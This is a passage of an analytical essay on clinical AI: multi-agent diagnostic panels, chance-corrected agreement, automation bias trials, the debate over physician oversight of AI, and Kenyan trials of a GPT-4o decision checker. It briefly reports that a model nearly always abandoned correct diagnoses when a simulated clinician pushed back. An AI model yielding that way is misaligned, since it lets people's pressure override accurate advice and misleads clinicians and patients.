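Developers sometimes run a clinical system several times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of reliability. By that measure, the one-sided chairs look most reliable. All three runs agreed in 85% of cases under the autocratic chair and 90% under the avoidant chair, compared with 50% under the neutral chair.

Suppose a chair chose surgery at random in 93% of runs (56 of 60), without looking at the patient. The probability that three runs of the same case would all end in surgery is (56/60)³, or about 0.81, and the probability that all three would order tests is close to zero. This chair would make the same choice in all three runs in about 81% of cases, compared with 85% for the real autocratic chair.

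| Chair | Operate now | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

Fleiss kappa, in the last column, makes the same correction using pairs of runs. Like the measure Goel and colleagues used to compare two models, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

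Under the autocratic chair, all three runs agreed in 17 of the 20 cases. In the other three cases the runs split two to one, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. Average pairwise agreement was therefore (17 + 3 × 1/3) / 20 = 0.90. By chance, two runs would agree with probability 0.933² + 0.067², which is 0.8756 using the unrounded proportions. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8756) / (1 − 0.8756) = 0.20.

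So the one-sided instructions raised raw agreement without raising kappa. Kappa is imprecise with only 20 cases, especially when one ruling dominates, so it is unclear from these data whether it fell or stayed the same. The comparison with the 81% and 86% agreement expected by chance is easier to trust.

One of the 20 cases was a 75-year-old man who had trouble walking. He had compression in his neck and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and either can cause this problem. In three runs, the neutral chair chose surgery once, conservative care once and more tests once. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus, so a physician who saw only its three identical rulings would have had no hint of a second possible cause. The real surgeons also operated on the neck first, but the man's walking kept getting worse over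 the following year, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

The correction matters most for decisions with few options, such as whether to operate or whether to admit a patient. When a panel can name any of hundreds of diseases, runs that answered at random would rarely agree, so repeated agreement is more informative. Bai and colleagues mention a diagnostic agent for which consistency between runs was the strongest sign of a correct diagnosis. Repeated runs still help find unstable cases, as long as the hospital also counts how often the system gives each answer across all its patients.

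### Sealed first opinions

The simplest remedy is to have each agent record its diagnosis before it sees the other agents' diagnoses. Most of the designs in MedAgentAudit already begin this way, but their discussions were no less repetitive. In ColaCare, where the agents first analyse the case independently, the auditor flagged repeated views in 99.96% of cases.

Sealing the agents' first answers is more useful for preserving evidence than for improving the discussion. Suppose three of five agents first name a clot in the lungs, and all five later agree on pneumonia. A physician who sees only the final vote has no reason to doubt it, but one who also sees the first answers knows that the discussion changed three of them and can ask why.

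Nobody appears to have measured how much sealing helps physicians who use machine panels. The closest result is from Everett and colleagues' trial, in which the AI's list matched the physician's far more often when the AI had seen the physician's answers. Sealing adds no model calls if the agents already answer separately, since the software only has to save those answers. But it makes more disagreements visible, and someone has to deal with them. It doesn't correct errors that the agents share from the start.

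### An agent assigned to dissent

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Catfish Agent, whose job is to disagree. Its role depends on how difficult the chair thinks the case is. In easy cases, it only comments on the chair's draft. In moderate cases, it joins a group of specialists, watches for missed diagnoses and weak reasoning, and objects more strongly the faster the others agree. In the hardest cases, it moves between teams and picks its own specialty. The discussion can end once two objections in a row have changed nothing.

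The dissenter did get the agents to discuss cases more often. On difficult MedQA questions, two earlier panel designs gave a final answer without any real discussion 61% and 64% of the time, compared with 17% for the panel with a dissenter. On PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, the rates were 61% and 89% for the earlier designs and 11% with the dissenter.

It is less certain that silence caused the errors. Wang and colleagues emphasise that silent discussions produced 61.9% of the wrong answers on MedQA from MedAgents, one of the earlier designs. But silent discussions also produced 64.0% of all its answers there, so those answers were wrong slightly less often than the others. In the other comparisons, answers from silent discussions were wrong somewhat more often, and Wang and colleagues report a significant association between silence and error for both designs.

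Across nine sets of difficult questions, the system's accuracy was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, the best single model in the comparison. The system ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on its own, so the system's gain over o3-mini alone works out to about 17 points. That gain includes the effects of the specialists, teams and extra rounds as well as the dissenter. On questions with images, the system beat MDAgents, which also uses a panel, by 5.3 points.

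The questions also favored a dissenter. On average, o3-mini alone answered only 28% of them correctly, so an agent that argued against the first answer was usually arguing against a mistake. If a dissenter persuaded a panel to correct 30% of its wrong answers and abandon 10% of its right ones, a panel that started at 28% accuracy would gain almost 19 percentage points, but one that started at 90% would lose 6.

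Adding a dissenter therefore makes the panel give up some right answers and requires extra model calls. It would make sense for a hospital to use a dissenter only on cases that already look doubtful, and to test it first on the hospital's own past cases, counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers the panel abandons.

### Re-reading the source record

Zhu, Gu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare each finding an agent reports with the original record or image before relying on the conclusion. This would have caught the "surgical clamp" at the first step. They did not test whether it improves diagnoses. However, their auditor made this comparison as part of its job, so its results give an idea of how well a machine would do it. The experts confirmed 13 of the auditor's 20 flags for unsupported observations and found two errors it had missed in 20 readings it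 had passed.

At that rate, a physician who followed up every flag would find a real error about two times in three, which seems worth the effort for a serious diagnosis. Each check also takes another call to a model, preferably not the one that made the first reading. Cases with images should come first, since most of the misreadings were in those cases.

Using a better model for the first reading may prevent more errors than checking the readings of a poor one. The rate of flagged image readings was 40.2% for Qwen-3VL and 8.3% for GPT-5.2, and a check that misses some errors would probably not close that gap.

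### Reporting minority views

Zhu, Gu and colleagues also want panels to show the physician how the agents voted, why some disagreed and which contradictions remain. They did not test this recommendation either. It could help only when some agent had the right answer, and it would not have helped in the pathology case, where the answer was unanimous, unless the panel had also reported earlier votes.

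The spine experiment offers some indirect evidence that the form of the report matters. One agent listed warning signs in each case, and the program gave the chair a separate list of those that could affect the decision. The neutral chair acted on 96% of the signs on that list. It left half of all the warning signs unaddressed, counting those that appeared only in the transcript. The signs on the list were also more important, which may explain part of the difference. Still, putting an objection where the chair or physician has to answer it seems safer than leaving it in a long transcript.

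Reading dissents takes a physician's time, and most dissents will be wrong. In the earlier example of three independent diagnosticians who are each right 80% of the time, the lone dissenter is right in one split out of five. To reduce the reading, a panel could show only dissents that name a dangerous and treatable disease.

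## Settling a disagreement between the machine and the physician

A physician who disagrees with a machine about a diagnosis must still decide how to care for the patient. A hospital can accept the physician's answer, accept the machine's, follow the more cautious of the two, ask a third party to arbitrate, or gather more evidence. Nobody appears to have compared all five rules on the same patients, but a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

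### What each rule does to errors and workload

Suppose a physician and a machine separately judge 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease.

| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the patient | 75 | 20 |
| Only the machine does | 15 | 70 |
| Only the physician does | 5 | 50 |
| Neither does | 5 | 760 |

The machine and the physician disagree about 140 patients. These cases are probably harder than average, so we assume a second physician would recognise the disease in 70% of the patients who have it and rule it out in 75% of those who don't. We also assume a further test would be right for 95% of each group.

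| Rule for disagreements | Missed disease | False alarms | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician's answer stands | 20 | 70 | None |
| The machine's answer stands | 10 | 90 | 30 more patients to follow up |
| The more cautious answer stands | 5 | 140 | 85 more patients to follow up |
| A second physician arbitrates | 11 | 50 | 140 second opinions |
| The team orders a further test | 6 | 26 | 140 tests |

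The best rule depends on how bad a miss is. With the losses from the earlier example (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a consultation), taking the more cautious answer gives a total loss of 1,200, compared with 1,450 for the machine's answer, 1,490 for arbitration and 2,350 for the physician's answer. If the loss for a miss is only 25, arbitration becomes the best of these four. If it is 100, the further test beats all of them as long as the test adds less than about 3.4 to the loss per patient. A blood test might meet that limit, but a biopsy probably would not.

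Sometimes neither answer is more cautious than the other. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lungs and a history of bleeding. The machine recommends a full dose of blood thinners because the clot might grow, while the physician recommends close monitoring because the drug might cause a bleed. The rule of choosing the more cautious answer suits screening, where one kind of error is clearly worse, but it cannot settle this case because each recommendation avoids a different risk.

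None of the rules helps the five patients whose disease both the physician and the machine missed, because the rules apply only when the two disagree. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the usual proposals for treating agreement as unproblematic. They cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a machine makes the same error as a physician and so makes the physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could estimate how often both make the same error by sending a random sample of the cases they agree on for a further opinion.

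The first rule also rarely works as the table assumes, because a physician with the final say has usually seen the machine's answer. Letting the physician decide could therefore be the best of the five rules or the worst. A physician who always recognised which answer was right would miss 5 patients and raise 20 false alarms, while one who always chose wrongly would miss 25 and raise 140.

### How well physicians use the machine's advice

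An early and much-cited trial suggests that physicians gain little from a machine's advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which ran in late 2023. It gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4 with their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

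GPT-4 may have given the physicians worse answers than the ones that scored 92%, so the trial does not show that they saw the better answer and rejected it. The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several versions. The physicians wrote their own questions, and 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot, had used it once, or used it less than once a month. The scoring also favored fluent writing, since findings for and against three diagnoses were worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2. GPT-4's score rests on three runs through six cases, so its lead over physicians working without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

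*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later trial in which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers put deliberate errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

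| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those physicians did as well as the first group when the advice was sound, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, almost 29 points below the first group. But real systems seldom give wrong advice half the time. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same effect would lower overall accuracy by about three points. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians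 with a fallible assistant do worse than physicians with none.

Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also learned ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

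The traffic light is a second opinion from three other models, and it probably looked better in the study than it would in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the three models had no particular reason to share them. Kim and colleagues found that when models made their own errors, pairs of them often chose the same wrong answer, and in those cases the light might well be green.

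### The argument that correction makes care worse

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue against giving physicians the last word. They contend that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together. If so, a physician who reviews the AI's answers to correct them would probably make care worse.

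The reasoning is strongest when put as arithmetic. Let a be the share of cases in which the machine is right, c the share of its wrong answers that the physician corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the physician spoils. The accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

The pair does better than the machine alone only if h, the share of the machine's right answers that the physician spoils, is smaller than c(1 − a)/a, where a is the machine's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that the physician corrects. Suppose the physician corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the physician can spoil up to 12.5% of its right answers before review does more harm than good. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. At 99.9%, the figure Emanuel uses in the interview in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), the limit is about one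 right answer in 2,000. So as the machine improves, a physician who gets no worse at reviewing can still go from improving the results to making them worse.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues gives a rough idea of where that point might be. Its physicians reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of cases with wrong advice and missed it in 9.5% of cases with sound advice. At those rates, the physician and machine together beat the machine alone only if the machine is right less than about 87% of the time. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the pair would be right about 89% of the time. The calculation relies on six written cases and artificial errors, and it includes physicians who never opened the advice, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it does show that the threshold can be well below 100%.

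According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis that extends beyond medicine, with at least 20 medical experiments among its 106. Pairing people with AI improved results where people had been better than the AI, and worsened results where the AI had been better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The review is weaker evidence than their essay needs, because a physician who doesn't improve on the AI's results hasn't necessarily made them worse.

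The essay gives two reasons to expect c to fall or h to rise. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which appears in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, which researchers have documented in endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies. Aversion is the opposite of the automation bias in Qazi and colleagues' trial, but the same physician can reject good advice on one patient and accept bad advice on the next. A hospital therefore needs to measure c and h separately, because the overall rate of overrides reveals neither.

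The essay uses chess as its historical example. A person working with a chess program could once outplay the program alone, but by 2017 programs alone had surpassed the best teams of people and programs. The comparison assumes too much, because a chess player and a program both see the whole board, while a physician may know something about the patient that nobody has entered into the machine.

Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Their stake is a good reason to check how the four chose their evidence, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because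 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on results from GPT-4 and o3, which newer models have also replaced. This is partly fair, because a newer model would probably also beat physicians if an old one did, while an old model's defeat is weak evidence about newer ones. But old studies, whatever their results, are a poor guide to how physicians will treat advice from a new model.

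The argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it applies to a physician who reviews every case and can override any answer. CoDoC passes only selected cases to a physician. In the tuberculosis simulations, this improved on three AI systems that were already more accurate than the radiologists, but it gave no significant improvement for the two best systems, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. Accuracy alone also doesn't settle whether review is worthwhile. If a physician wrongly changes ten correct diagnoses of minor illnesses but catches one missed heart attack, the pair's accuracy falls, but the patients are probably better off.

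### What the two sides actually dispute

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three trials that scored physicians, physicians with AI, and AI alone on the same kind of task. The table adds the trial by Everett and colleagues.

| Trial and model | What the score measured | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues 2024, GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
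| Goh and colleagues 2025, GPT-4 | Management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues 2025, fine-tuned PaLM 2 | Right diagnosis among the top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues 2026, customised GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

Physicians with AI roughly matched AI alone in the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, and came close in Everett and colleagues' trial, so involving a physician doesn't always worsen the AI's performance. But physicians did not improve on the AI in any of the four trials, and a physician who copied its every answer would also have matched it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), from *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person with a computer outperforms either alone.

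All four trials used written cases, so the physicians had no information that the machine lacked. The most important factual question between the two sides is probably whether physicians would have such information at the bedside, and whether it would matter. Emanuel and colleagues expect machines to be better at collecting the facts as well. They cite a test of AMIE, Google's conversational system, in which physicians rated its questions about the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 50% for human physicians. But the patients were actors, and the human physicians had to consult by text chat, which they were not used to.

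Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians working with AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". In an interview for Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he says that patients may have a hundred facts and no way of knowing which one is important, which physicians spend years learning to judge. He expects patients with serious or complex illnesses to value seeing a person. He also accepts that keeping a physician in the loop might lower the pair's performance, and wants studies to test this.

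He therefore objects to full autonomy only in some cases. He sees no reason why a patient should need a physician for a prescription if an AI can correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection, and he doubts that primary care can recover if every decision needs human oversight. According to KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he prefers to build trust in steps, as the driverless taxi company Waymo did. Wachter and Emanuel have also written together, with Alon Bergman, in favour of licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. The American Medical Association disagrees with Emanuel more than Wachter does. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that "physicians have to be in the loop".

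Sumant Ranji of UCSF objects to the kind of evidence the essay uses. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, he argues that decades of work on the quality of care show that better scores on measurable steps, such as ordering the right tests, do not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not lower the rate of treatment failure.

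This is a strong argument against removing physicians now. However, the Kenyan trial tested an AI that advised clinicians, so its result counts against AI-aided physicians at least as much as against AI alone. Emanuel concedes in Southwick's interview that few of the studies took place in real care, and he blames the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules for holding back studies in that setting.

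The two sides also differ on whether physicians will get better or worse at correcting a machine. Emanuel and colleagues predict that they will get worse as they come to rely on AI. The gains from structured comparison in Everett and colleagues' trial and from the traffic light suggest that better design can help them improve. Both could happen, and measuring c and h over several years in the same hospital would show which effect is larger.

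### Whether a machine can be a peer

Philosophers ask when someone else's disagreement is a reason to doubt one's own judgment. They usually consider epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. If two physicians who are peers disagree, and neither has an independent reason to think the other made a mistake, many philosophers hold that both should become less confident.

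Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel argued in 2022 that a diagnostic AI is not a physician's peer. As Pozzi and colleagues summarise their view, two physicians can explain their reasons to each other, improve their judgment by doing so, and share responsibility for the decision, but a physician and a machine cannot do these things on equal terms. Pozzi and colleagues agree that "peer" describes a diagnostic AI poorly, because notions such as intelligence and freedom from bias hardly apply to software.

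A machine's disagreement can be a reason for doubt even if the machine isn't a peer. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a machine 90%, with independent errors. Only the physician is right in 8% of cases and only the machine in 18%, so when they disagree, the physician is right just 31% of the time. If they share more errors, so that both are wrong in 7% of cases instead of 2%, that figure falls to 19%. The calculation uses only error rates, so it would work equally well for a blood test. The machine's inability to give reasons does affect how the physician can find out who is wrong.

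Kempt and Nagel wrote before the public release of ChatGPT, and language models can now state reasons and respond to objections, so even that inability is less clear than it was. But the exchange may be of little use. In Lopez and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o nearly always gave up a correct diagnosis when a simulated clinician argued against it, and a model that gives in that easily cannot help settle a disagreement.

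Some philosophers think the physician should normally defer to the machine. Bjerring and Busch (2021), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, hold that a practitioner facing an epistemically superior AI should align her verdict with the AI's, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy is only one consideration, and that the physician and the machine may have different evidence. In their clot example, the patient tells the physician about bad experiences with blood thinners, while the machine has only the scan and perhaps the patient's record.

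Before anyone decides whom to trust, the physician can therefore give the machine any relevant fact it lacked and ask again. The physician should leave out any opinion, since models tend to follow a clinician's lead. If the machine's answer changes, the disagreement was about evidence and may be over. If it doesn't change, the two weigh the evidence differently or put different values on the outcomes. In the clot case, valuing the outcomes means weighing a bleed against a larger clot, and the patient has more right to do that than the physician or the machine. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the physician then has a duty of monitoring and transparency, which includes telling the patient about the clot that both the physician and the machine recognise.

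### Calling in a second physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge. The rule is attractive because doubtful cases get extra attention and the two physicians can explain their decision to the patient and to each other.

How many patients a rule sends to a second physician depends on what it counts as a contradiction. Most of the final diagnoses in the Mayo Clinic study only refined the original one, and a rule that counted refinements as contradictions would have sent nearly nine in ten of those patients to a second physician. A stricter definition could still send many, since the hospital physicians Burden and colleagues studied often gave different advice when both had adequate information.

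Pozzi and colleagues raise two further objections. A clot in the lungs needs prompt treatment, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient. The second physician might also propose a third treatment, adding to the disagreement. A protocol could address the delay by naming a provisional treatment for emergencies, but only if the physician and the machine don't disagree about that treatment. It could prevent a third proposal by having the second physician choose between the first two, but this would exclude the right treatment when both are wrong.

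A second physician may also repeat the first one's mistake, because physicians share training and blind spots, and the two would then outvote a machine that was right. Loyalty to a colleague could add to this bias. The hospital could reduce the effect of loyalty by showing the second physician both opinions in the same format, without saying which came from the machine, or by asking for a diagnosis before showing either. Nobody appears to have tested unlabelled opinions for this purpose.

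Using another AI as the arbitrator would be faster, but there is little evidence that it would be reliable. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted a head scan and then graded each other's answers. One model reported a recent stroke with swelling, while another reported an old stroke with shrinkage of the brain. The experiment used only one scan, so it illustrates one kind of failure but does not show how often it happens.

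### Gathering more evidence, or finding a middle course

Disagreement can also be a reason to re-examine the case. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the physician might suspend judgment, repeat the diagnostic process, collect further evidence, adjust a dose, or refer the patient to a different specialist. Collecting more evidence is often the most sensible response when a quick test would tell the two diagnoses apart. For the Boston patient with lupus, an ultrasound of the heart might have been more useful than another opinion.

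Compromise is riskier. In the clot example, the physician settles on a short course of blood thinners, between the machine's full dose and her own plan of no drug. Compromise makes no sense when the choice is between two diseases. It may be reasonable when the options differ only in amount, but even then, half a dose can leave a patient with the side effects and too little of the benefit.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol for disagreements is desirable, because the sources of disagreement vary too much. But they criticise existing guidelines for being so vague that users cannot tell when to override AI, and their own conclusion leaves users in much the same position. A physician on a night shift needs a default rule, and the hospital can still list exceptions, such as when the machine lacked a relevant fact, treatment cannot wait, or the choice depends on the patient's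 values.

### Who answers for the decision

Law and professional guidance make it hard to adopt a rule that the machine's answer always stands. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles call, with few exceptions, for a human who can override a medical AI. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such texts establish that a person can override the machine, but not when the person should.

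A physician who can override a diagnostic AI may also be held responsible for not doing so. In the Health Populi interview, Wachter describes a concern raised by Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law. In her scenario, a physician learns to trust an AI that was right the last 20 times, the AI then makes a serious mistake, and the patient sues the physician, who is left "holding the bag". Twenty right answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a system that is wrong in one case out of ten has a 12% chance of producing such a run.

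Liability could push physicians towards the cautious rule even where the hospital has chosen another one. If the software records every disagreement, a patient's lawyer could use the record against a physician who dismissed a warning. Physicians are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary scan. In the invented example, following every warning would raise the physician's false alarms from 70 to 140. The push towards caution is a prediction from incentives, and its size would depend on how courts treat such records.

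Liability would still be a problem if the AI worked without a physician. Emanuel lists it among the unsettled questions about autonomous AI, and he expects the public to forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. A licence for autonomous systems, as he, Bergman and Wachter propose, would at least let a regulator decide in advance who is responsible. Until then, a hospital that wants its physicians to follow a sound rule instead of the legally safest one could put the rule in writing and agree to defend anyone who follows it.

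## Testing a consultation protocol in patient care

A hospital with a written consultation rule still has to find out whether patients do better under it. Most results so far come from written cases or old records, where the answer didn't affect anyone's treatment. Researchers have studied two uses of AI in actual patient care: a tool that checks clinicians' decisions in African primary care, and systems that help radiologists screen for breast cancer.

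### A checker in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gives a second opinion during the visit:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the history or the diagnosis, and moves on to the next one.
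2. The software sends the record so far to the model, with instructions that include a summary of the relevant guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge.
4. The clinician changes the decision or leaves it. After a change, the model checks again.

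In an earlier version, clinicians had to request the check, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also had to experiment with the timing. When the check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

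| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

In the first month, errors in history-taking fell by 17% and errors in the choice of tests by 14%, both statistically significant reductions. Errors in diagnosis fell by only 6% and errors in treatment by 4%, and neither reduction was significant. A likely reason is that clinicians who saw the tool's red flags were doing little more about them than clinicians who did not. Penda ran the tool silently for the other half of the clinicians and recorded the flags they would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red flag still in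 place. Penda then sped up the software, coached the clinicians and told each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red flag fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

The main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to record more, and a fuller note can look like better care even if the patient gets the same treatment. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes are most likely to have this effect. The ratings were also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.23 between two physicians judging whether the same visit contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and employs several of the authors.

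Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and follow-up answers were missing for about 60% of patients.

### The randomized trial

The stricter test began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites in his reply to Emanuel and colleagues.

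The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had the tool.

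Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw rates slightly favour the control group while the adjusted result favours the tool, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics have more failures than others, or record more of them, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted result is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

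The notes again improved with the tool. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care, but the measures that didn't rely on opinions of the notes barely changed. The tool made no detectable difference to antibiotic use in patients with fever, to malaria prescriptions, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

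### Why better decisions might not show up in patients

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. A standard calculation, using the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician, suggests that detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients. The trial's advisers estimated that detecting a difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000. Such events occurred in 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other, which is far too few to show that the tool is safe.

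Patients also recover despite many wrong decisions. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Errors in managing high blood pressure may take years to cause harm, but outcomes in the trial were counted for only two weeks.

The two groups of clinicians may have been too similar. Agweyu and colleagues mention that the clinicians worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other, and that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Some of the control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red flags, and the share of visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. Whatever those clinicians remembered would have helped their patients in the control group.

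Finally, clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study had relied on coaching and rankings. A panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red flags and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in far fewer cases than that, so much of the problem was probably that they followed only part of it.

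### When the judge has examined the patient

It is also possible that decisions improved less than the notes did. A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested this directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper without peer review, enrolled 660 patients at two clinics between January and May 2025. Each patient went through the same sequence:

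1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic, who had seen neither plan, examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.
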